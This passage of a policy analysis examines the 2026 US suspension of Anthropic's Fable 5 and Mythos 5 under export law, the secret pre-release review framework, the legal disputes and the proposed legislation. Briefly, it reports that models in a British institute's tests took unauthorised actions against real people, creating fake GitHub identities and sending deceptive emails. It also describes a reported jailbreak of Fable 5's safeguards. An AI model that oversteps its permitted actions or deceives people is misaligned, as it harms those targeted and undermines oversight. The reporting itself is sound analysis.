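The first organised protest came from the people the order was supposed to help. On Sunday 14 June a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Other signatories included Moussouris, the computer scientist Paul Vixie, Veracode's co-founder Chris Wysopal and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter had just over 40 signatures that evening and more than 100 by Tuesday, when AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) appeared.

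The signatories argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". They said the bypass only let users review code for security flaws, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They agreed with Anthropic that other available models could do the same, as SC Media reported. In their view, the order therefore hurt people defending software more than it hurt attackers.

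*On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by the security group AI Village, which helped draft the letter, added that many independent and open-source developers rely on AI coding tools because attackers now exploit newly reported flaws so quickly. Many of those developers are not American, so an order against foreign users can weaken software that Americans use too.

Four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In the letter, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they requested the evidence behind the order and asked what would persuade the department to lift it and who in the administration would decide. They also asked whether the department meant to apply such controls generally and, if so, whether it would first publish a rule for comment. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to hear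 the answers in a classified meeting.

The department apparently did not answer publicly before July, when Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and annoying the committee could have put that increase at risk.

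The order also embarrassed the administration, which was trying to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told Axios that officials' willingness to cut off foreign users so abruptly showed they no longer cared about the strategy behind their own export programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

This political damage was real but fairly small. The protesters won sympathy from both parties, and the department faced a letter and some hostile questions, but it kept all its powers. Many critics objected more to how officials had used the power than to the power itself. AI Village accepted that governments have a right to regulate AI companies. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. A suspension with published evidence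 and a clear standard would probably meet much less opposition.

### What the exception leaves behind

Even if officials singled out Anthropic, its customers would still have reason to worry. Anthropic is a leading developer, its case against the Pentagon is ongoing, and Lutnick kept the right to bring back the controls. Another dispute could lead to a second suspension, and a different administration might have a similar dispute with another company.

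A measure aimed at one company can also become usable against others, as in the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth excluded Claude after a disagreement over Anthropic's terms, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling interprets a law that applies to every contractor. CCIA, a technology trade association, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened what can count as a supply chain risk. Anthropic objected in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

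No court has approved the June export order in this way, but Kessler, the head of BIS, already presents it as a lesson for the whole industry. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward when the review of new models was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they stayed away, S&P Global reported. This is the clearest evidence against the view that the suspension was an exception, because whatever led to the order, Kessler was using it a month later to pressure companies that had no quarrel with the administration.

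Officials may also compare the results of the two disputes. The Pentagon's designation led to months of litigation, and a court ruled that part of it was illegal. The export-control letter produced commitments from Anthropic within 18 days, with no court ruling. An official choosing between the two methods would have good reason to prefer the letter.

The speed of the settlement is weak evidence that the government regretted the order. An official had predicted at the start, in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the order would last a few weeks, and it lasted about that long. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the lifting as the latest in a series of reversals, so the government could change course again.

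A second company's refusal would be the best test of whether officials were punishing Anthropic or following a general policy. Suppose a developer on good terms with the White House released a model as capable as Mythos 5, someone reported a similar bypass, and the developer declined to withdraw the model. Officials would be applying a general policy if they sent the developer the same letter, but would have treated Anthropic more harshly if they did nothing. If the developer agreed to withdraw the model, we still wouldn't know, because officials would never have to decide whether to issue an order.

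Internal records could settle sooner whether the June order was punishment or general policy. In the California case, the date of Michael's memo helped Lin conclude that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic first and justified it afterwards. For the June order, the equivalent records would be the National Security Agency's check of the Amazon report and any assessment by CAISI. If officials made those assessments before Lutnick's letter and judged rival models by the same standard, that would point to a general policy. If they assembled their case afterwards, or never looked at the rivals, punishment would be more likely.

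## The case that governments will restrict models before release instead

Customers were already using Fable 5 when officials objected to it, which made the dispute damaging for both sides. If officials raise their objections before a launch, they will rarely need to recall a model. On this third view, suspensions stay rare, but counting them misses a good deal of government control. When officials let only 20 companies use a new model, they have not withdrawn anything, so the decision does not count as a suspension, even though everyone else is as unable to use the model as Anthropic's customers were in June.

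US practice since June fits this view fairly well. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and by early December no second suspension had become public. But the government has published so little that outsiders can't easily tell whether it is still restricting models quietly or has mostly stopped.

### Executive Order 14409

The Commerce Department had arranged to test frontier models well before June. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials at the time wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release.

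President Trump's order of 2 June set up a more formal procedure. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design it. It has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, develop a classified benchmark of how capable AI models are in cyber operations, and set a threshold.
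2. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

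Under the order's third step, the period of up to 30 days ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can be the only users, so a model could stay with a few approved companies for months without anyone exceeding the 30 days or suspending anything.

The final version cut the earlier draft's 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added Commerce Secretary Lutnick to the officials the agencies must consult.

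The order also has a clause, which the administration has relied on ever since, under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section to create a licence, but the clause does not ban licensing altogether, and another section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. A third provision prevents companies from enforcing the order in court. Lutnick could therefore restrict Anthropic's models under export law without contradicting the text, whatever the order had led developers to expect.

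Lawyers quickly warned their clients that the voluntary procedure could expand. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described it as voluntary in form but noted how much permanent machinery it created. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) said it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

### The restriction of GPT-5.6

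Officials acted before the agencies had finished. On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and would be "approving access customer by customer". In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) reported that the request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, and described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

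OpenAI announced the limited preview two days later. It covered the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. About 20 partners had access during the preview, according to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

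OpenAI did not place Sol in its highest category of cyber risk. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. On one benchmark it was competitive with the version of Mythos that Anthropic introduced in April, so officials who compared Sol with Mythos had some reason to worry. The reason the preview also covered Terra and Luna is less clear. Officials may have set a lower bar than they had in June, or OpenAI may have wanted to launch the three models together.

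OpenAI released all three to the public on 9 July, after CAISI tested them and the company sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman told CNBC that Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross had taken part in a "collaborative back and forth", in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

Anthropic's negotiations in June had also involved technical staff in Washington and senior officials, but its customers lost access for 18 days to a model they were already using. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for a new model while their existing ones kept working. An official who wanted changes to a model would have good reason to seek them before release, as in OpenAI's case.

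### The framework nobody outside has seen

Officials soon appeared to want more say over who gets early access. On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, the developers had chosen the companies themselves, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that both lists now needed government approval through a new programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026), more tentative about the same CNBC report, described a central body that would have to approve partners in future launches. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. If CNBC's sources were right, officials had gained a veto over partners and gone beyond the June order, which had them choose partners jointly with the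 developer.

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete, but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, officials reviewed it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. Only participating companies would get the details (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in a post (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public, and Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) reported the same on 13 October.

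Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026) took this to mean that a developer's staff might be unable to use its best model freely while Washington examined it (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

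The phrase "state-of-the-art" could greatly reduce the number of models officials review. A fixed threshold for cyber ability would cover more models as the technology improved. If a model must also be among the best available, older ones drop out when better ones arrive, and the number under review may stay small. Officials could then examine each model closely, but they could also argue about which ones are the best.

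*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework excludes open-weight models, citing three people familiar with the policy. Axios added that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once they are released. This exemption is strange if the purpose is to catch dangers before release, because open-weight models cannot be recalled and so would benefit most from early review. It may have more to do with competition from China, or with how little Washington could do about a Chinese developer that ignored the framework.

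### The autumn releases

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, first to organisations in the Daybreak programme, and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this category as models that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

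Yet *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters the government had requested no changes. In June, officials had held back a model that OpenAI rated as less dangerous than Astra. They may have become more relaxed as they gained experience with these reviews. But OpenAI may also have made changes before they could ask. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had already slowed the release to add safety tests, and both versions of Astra blocked the most advanced cyber abilities. If OpenAI took these precautions partly to satisfy Washington, the government influenced the release without requesting changes.

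Astra also bears on whether officials singled out Anthropic. In June they explained that rival models did not reach the level of Mythos. In September OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), and no suspension followed. High capability alone evidently does not trigger an order. But OpenAI had cooperated throughout, so we can't infer from the release how officials would have treated a less cooperative OpenAI.

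Anthropic's November release suggests that controls on access may have loosened. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that Fable 5.2 was available to all users and invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes. In late June, organisations had needed a place on Lutnick's list to use Mythos 5. Officials may still have a say in who passes Anthropic's checks.

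Most of this applies only to the United States. Constantin pointed out that the European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once it is on the market. Using them to restrict a model would therefore mean withdrawing it, so pre-release review in the United States does not make suspensions less likely in Europe.

### Whether voluntary review is licensing in practice

In August, Adam Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary "in name only". Conner, who also wrote the October article, is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning Washington think tank that published the piece. A licensing authority decides what standard a product must meet and when a company may sell it. Conner thought the administration was now doing both for frontier models, and also choosing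 who could use them early, after a series of steps that would not individually amount to licensing.

The June suspension is central to this argument. Conner was certain that OpenAI had taken note of it before agreeing to limit GPT-5.6, and he saw the export controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. If he is right, OpenAI's consent shows little about whether it could have refused. Altman sounded reluctant when he announced the preview with the words "Bad news".

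Critics with different politics have reached similar conclusions. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan quoted Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, as saying that the US had had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the question of who may use these models is quietly moving out of open politics.

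The administration denies that companies need its permission to release models. When a source told Axios that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. The official said that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any tests or meetings were voluntary, and cited the June order's clause on mandatory licensing.

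A licence differs from a request in what happens to a company that goes ahead without approval. No developer is known to have released a covered model against the government's wishes, so no case settles the dispute. The administration is right that its framework contains no known penalty. But Kessler largely conceded Conner's point about the threat when he reminded Congress of the tools BIS could use against companies that didn't take part.

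The word "licensing" is still misleading in one respect, because a licence normally protects the company that holds it. The company knows the criteria, can often appeal against a refusal, and can sell its product while it keeps to the terms. Developers here have no such protection, so they may carry much of the burden of a licensing system without its main benefit. For example, Brockman reported that the government wanted no changes to Astra, but the Commerce Department could still restrict it later.

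Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objected to a president restricting models alone and in secret. An administration could, for instance, give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. Conner wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

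### Whether early review prevents suspensions

Officials who review a model early can find a fault while the developer still has time to repair it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the June order might help agencies detect vulnerabilities and ways to abuse models earlier. It also warns that a review could be too short, or the definition of a covered model too narrow.

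Fable 5 is a discouraging example. By Anthropic's account, the government had helped test the safeguards before launch, yet Amazon's researchers quickly found a bypass. Reviewers are at a disadvantage. Suppose they find 45 of a model's 50 narrow jailbreaks. Far more people start looking after the release, and only one of them needs to find one of the remaining five.

Serious problems can also emerge after a review. In July, Britain's institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, Nolan reported. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. CAISI had tested Sol before its public release, and US officials had spent more than two weeks negotiating over Mythos 5. The institute had given the models internet access and switched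 off important safeguards, so ordinary users would not have encountered the same behaviour. No government publicly issued an order in response.

Early review probably reduces suspensions more by helping the two sides agree on which faults they can tolerate than by finding every fault. If officials had accepted in May that Fable 5 would have narrow jailbreaks, Amazon's report might have led to a routine repair. The talks also let officials and engineers get to know each other, which could have helped on the Friday when officials said they couldn't reach Amodei. But a developer can't know what officials have agreed to tolerate until officials define "national security risk", and the August framework apparently leaves the term undefined.

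Early review could also make a later suspension easier to justify. In June the government published no test to support its order. For a covered model, officials would already have a benchmark result, a formal NSA finding that the model had dangerous cyber abilities, and a record of the safeguards the developer demonstrated. If the safeguards later failed or the developer weakened them, officials could accuse it of selling something different from what they reviewed. A developer might struggle to answer, because the benchmark is classified and the order lets officials decide how much of their assessment to share.

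These effects probably differ between companies. Officials are less likely to be surprised by a developer that takes part in reviews and keeps its safeguards in place, and they have some interest in defending a model they reviewed. They have no such reason for restraint with a developer that stays out, and its absence may look suspicious if someone reports a flaw. The record since June is consistent with this, since GPT-5.6 and Astra both went through government review and stayed available. But that record covers only a handful of releases over a few months, and models that never go through review may seldom be powerful enough to alarm anyone.

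### What a refusal would cost

Under the June order, a developer that declines to take part faces no penalty. It might even lose less time by declining, even if its model were later suspended, because a full review delays a launch by up to 30 days and the only suspension so far lasted 18.

An outage costs a developer more than a delay because customers have already built the model into their work. Suppose a day of outage costs five times as much as a day of delay, so that an 18-day suspension costs as much as a 90-day delay. Joining a pre-release review that delays a launch by 13 days, as long as the GPT-5.6 preview lasted, is then worthwhile only if refusing would raise the chance of such a suspension by more than about 14 percentage points. For a 30-day delay, the threshold is about 33 points. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a developer worried only about outages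 would need to take the threat of suspension quite seriously before joining.

Refusing has other disadvantages that are harder to measure in days. TechTarget doubted that the review would be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. Large developers also have other business with the officials who review their models. Altman confirmed in July, for example, that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. A developer that refused would probably also lose influence over which partners get early access.

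Taking part has drawbacks besides the delay. The Congressional Research Service noted that companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that attackers could target a government store of those details.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought that these calculations would not matter much in a serious case. Once the White House decided that a model was a security risk, its developer would have no real room to refuse, Ji argued in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Ji called this a system of soft compliance. According to Nolan, the companies at the August meeting agreed to the framework, so the penalty for refusing is still unknown. This uncertainty helps officials, because a cautious company will tend to assume that the penalty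 is high.

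## Whether the legal power can be used again

Officials get much of their influence over developers from the threat of another suspension. That threat would be weaker if a court had found the June order unlawful, but no court is known to have ruled on it. The Commerce Department could still send a similar letter, and the developer would have to obey it before contesting it. The outcome of a challenge would depend mainly on whether a company "exports" an AI model when the model answers a foreigner's prompt.

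Rozenshtein thought the legal framework behind the order was at least "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. He thought export law could cover some of what an AI company does, but found it far from clear that it covered ordinary use of a model over the internet. That doubt brings his view closer to that of *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a more sceptical essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, which called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

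### The provisions Lutnick cited

The Harvard Law Review essay relied on the text of the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. In it, Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises those regulations. It allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

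The military-intelligence rule fits the order badly. Lutnick barred all foreign nationals, which in these regulations means everyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident and every organisation not incorporated in the United States. He did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Officials could reply that Russian intelligence might reach Fable 5 through a customer in a friendly country, and Reuters reported that the letter mentioned diversion. But that reasoning would let the department stop exports of almost any useful product to anyone, which would make the list of countries pointless.

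The power over emerging technology suits a new AI model better and might justify a worldwide order. But as the essay pointed out, neither provision establishes that using a model remotely is an export.

An "is informed" letter binds the company as soon as it arrives, so Lutnick did not have to publish a rule first. BIS had used such letters before June to block sales of advanced chips to China. A company that receives one can apply for a licence, but it can't lawfully continue the restricted activity while it waits. The Justice Department notes in a court filing that wilfully violating an export order is a crime, so few executives would keep a model online to test whether a letter is valid.

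### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Rozenshtein distinguished between a model's weights, its outputs and remote use of the model. The weights, or trained parameters, are the easiest part to treat as an export, because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them but not the users.

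The government's list of export-controlled items also has no entry in force for model weights. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have added one, but BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025. The lack of an entry may be one reason officials used a letter aimed at particular transactions.

Outputs raise a different problem. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might count as controlled technology, and the user would plainly have received them. The Harvard Law Review essay argued in response that Lutnick had restricted two models by name, without identifying any dangerous outputs or the controlled items they might help to build. He was also restricting answers that did not exist yet, most of which would have had nothing to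 do with weapons. Rozenshtein thought that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous outputs. The legal case would then depend on the disputed jailbreak, and this argument is weak if Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately.

The June order restricted remote use, where the department's case is most doubtful. The deemed-export rule applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user is in much the same position as a cloud customer, because they send a prompt and get an answer but never see the weights, architecture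 or source code. The essay therefore called it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release. If it isn't one, the department had no authority to cut off foreign nationals inside the country.

The department has a similar difficulty with users abroad. Lutnick's letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States, but companies like Anthropic typically run their models on American servers. Reddie (2026), who studies technology and security at the University of California, Berkeley, observed in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that foreign customers gain access to a capability without possessing the technology. Reddie thought it was unsettled whether existing law covers this.

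### The argument from distillation

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If a foreign laboratory can rebuild much of Fable 5's ability this way, Anthropic is in effect transferring the model a little at a time. The department could cite Anthropic's own warnings that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models.

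The Harvard Law Review essay responded by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, though this is slow and difficult. Even so, the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

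Distillation also requires a very large number of queries. The risk of it could justify a limit on heavy use, or an order against particular laboratories, but a developer who asks Fable 5 to fix a web page is not copying the model. A court might still defer to officials who said they could not tell in advance which users would copy it.

The regulations also exempt software that a company has already distributed widely. If answering a prompt counts as releasing the model, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public three days before the order, so the exemption might apply. If it does not count, there was no export to control. The department could argue that customers who use a model through an account, under a company's terms, have not received published software. The exemption would help Anthropic less with Mythos 5, which only a small number of partners could use.

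Some export lawyers find the government's case stronger. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, called it persuasive because export controls have always covered intangible technology and a cautious official would stop a possible deemed export before settling the technical facts. But Loveless treated it as undisputed that the government may restrict exports of dangerous AI, and did not discuss whether a user's prompt leads to a release.

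A future letter could avoid some of these objections by covering only weights, certain dangerous outputs or people from a few countries. The narrower wording might not help customers much. If the department barred only Chinese and Russian nationals, Anthropic would still have to know every user's nationality, which it did not know in June. Businesses that build on a model would have the same problem with their own staff and software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company might need to control every internal tool or automated agent that passes requests to a restricted model, because a foreign employee could be using the model indirectly.

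No other existing power is an easy replacement. The Treasury administers sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But that act protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, an executive order on foreign threats to American information technology is also a poor fit because it was written to control imports.

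### A lawsuit that may end without an answer

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and operating its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that Legion employs Canadian developers working from Canada. They would have lost access even if Anthropic had found a way to keep its American users online.

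Legion argued that no export classification covered access to AI models in the cloud, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. It had to challenge the government's authority because section 4821 of the Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A customer who objects only to how officials weighed the evidence therefore has little legal basis to sue.

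Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. By early December there was no public report of a ruling, a dismissal or a settlement in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*.

Federal courts may never rule on the main question, because they decide only live disputes. Once Fable 5 was available again, cancelling the order would have changed nothing for Legion. The government can therefore ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot, meaning that there is nothing left to decide. In July, a judge followed an appeals court's instructions and reopened an unrelated case, involving the American Association of University Professors, solely to dismiss it as moot (Georgetown Law, *Order of Dismissal*, 2026).

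Legion could reply that the government remains free to repeat the order. Courts are often reluctant to let a defendant end a lawsuit by stopping something it could start again, and Lutnick expressly kept the right to reimpose the controls. Courts also sometimes rule on a dispute that has ended if disputes of that kind always end too soon for a ruling and the same plaintiff is likely to face the same treatment again. The 18-day order was short, but the government could argue that Anthropic's new safeguards had removed the reason for it and that another order affecting Legion is speculative.

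The Pentagon dispute produced rulings because the government kept defending its measures in court instead of withdrawing them. Judge Lin blocked them with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. In late August she ruled against the government again, finding that it had acted from a desire to make "a public example" of the company (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). So judges will sometimes question a claim of national security, and can do so within weeks. At that pace, however, an injunction against the June order would have come at about the time Lutnick lifted it. A customer facing a suspension of a few weeks would need an emergency injunction in the first days, when the judge would have little evidence and officials would be warning of cyberattacks.

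Anthropic was better placed to sue than Legion, but it had more to gain from negotiating than from suing. Its models returned because it reached an agreement with Lutnick, and a lawsuit might have delayed that. Officials can lift an order if they expect to lose in court. Both sides may therefore keep settling without establishing whether the power exists.

The lack of a ruling probably helps the government more than the developers. Officials can point to an order that worked and that no court has rejected, while a developer resisting a new order has no judgment to cite. The government's legal position might also improve with time. The Harvard Law Review essay noted that Congress appears to have accepted BIS's authority over deemed exports partly by leaving it alone. If BIS keeps treating remote use as an export and Congress does nothing, government lawyers could make the same argument about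 AI models.

### Bills that would change the answer

Congress could settle the question by granting the power, limiting it or requiring court approval. The table compares the June order with four proposals.

| Route | Who can block a model | What they must show | Likely effect on suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export law, as used in June | Commerce Department | No published standard | Hard to predict |
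| Remote Access Security Act, House version | Commerce Department | Use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | More frequent, if the act covers AI models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A trigger such as loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | More frequent |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More predictable |
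| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act | Rarer |

The Remote Access Security Act has advanced furthest. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its sponsors were mainly worried about China using advanced American chips through cloud services. The act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items, much as it does for exports. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* quotes the standard in the table. That standard is low, because officials need only find that the item's use "could" pose a serious risk.

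If the House version became law and BIS treated a frontier model as a controlled item, officials would no longer need to argue that an answer to a prompt releases technology. They would have a much stronger defence in court, but would still not have to say how dangerous a model must be before they can suspend it. The act would make suspensions easier but not much more predictable.

The Senate version may not cover AI models at all. Sen. McCormick's office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) describes a bill about access to controlled technology through "cloud infrastructure". *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from IAPS, a think tank that wants the bill to pass, argues that the Senate's definition of such infrastructure is too narrow even for rented computing power. A subscription to Fable 5 looks even less like infrastructure. The House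 bill was awaiting action by the Senate Banking Committee when Latham & Watkins wrote about it, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it at the end of July as still moving through Congress.

The Senate sponsors also said that current law "does not explicitly address" remote access. Opponents of the June order can cite this as evidence that BIS lacked the power, but not as proof, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency may already have.

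### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Trahan had written that Mythos's cyber abilities helped persuade her to support an earlier draft, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Under the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, its release or even its use inside the company. The procedure has several safeguards that Anthropic lacked in June:

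- The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
- A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after a fresh finding.
- Each order must give its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress receives a copy.
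- The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Customers would know how long an order could last and what would end it. Outages might not be shorter, though, since even a provisional order could last two and a half times as long as the June suspension. The threshold is also looser than "imminent" suggests, because the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the disaster would happen years from now, so the definition would give a Secretary room to act early.

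Still, the Amazon report would probably not have met the standard if Anthropic's account of it is right. A few minor vulnerabilities that were already known fall far short of a billion dollars in damage. A Secretary could argue that the real danger was what a wider failure of the safeguards would expose, but would have to make that argument in writing and defend it at a hearing.

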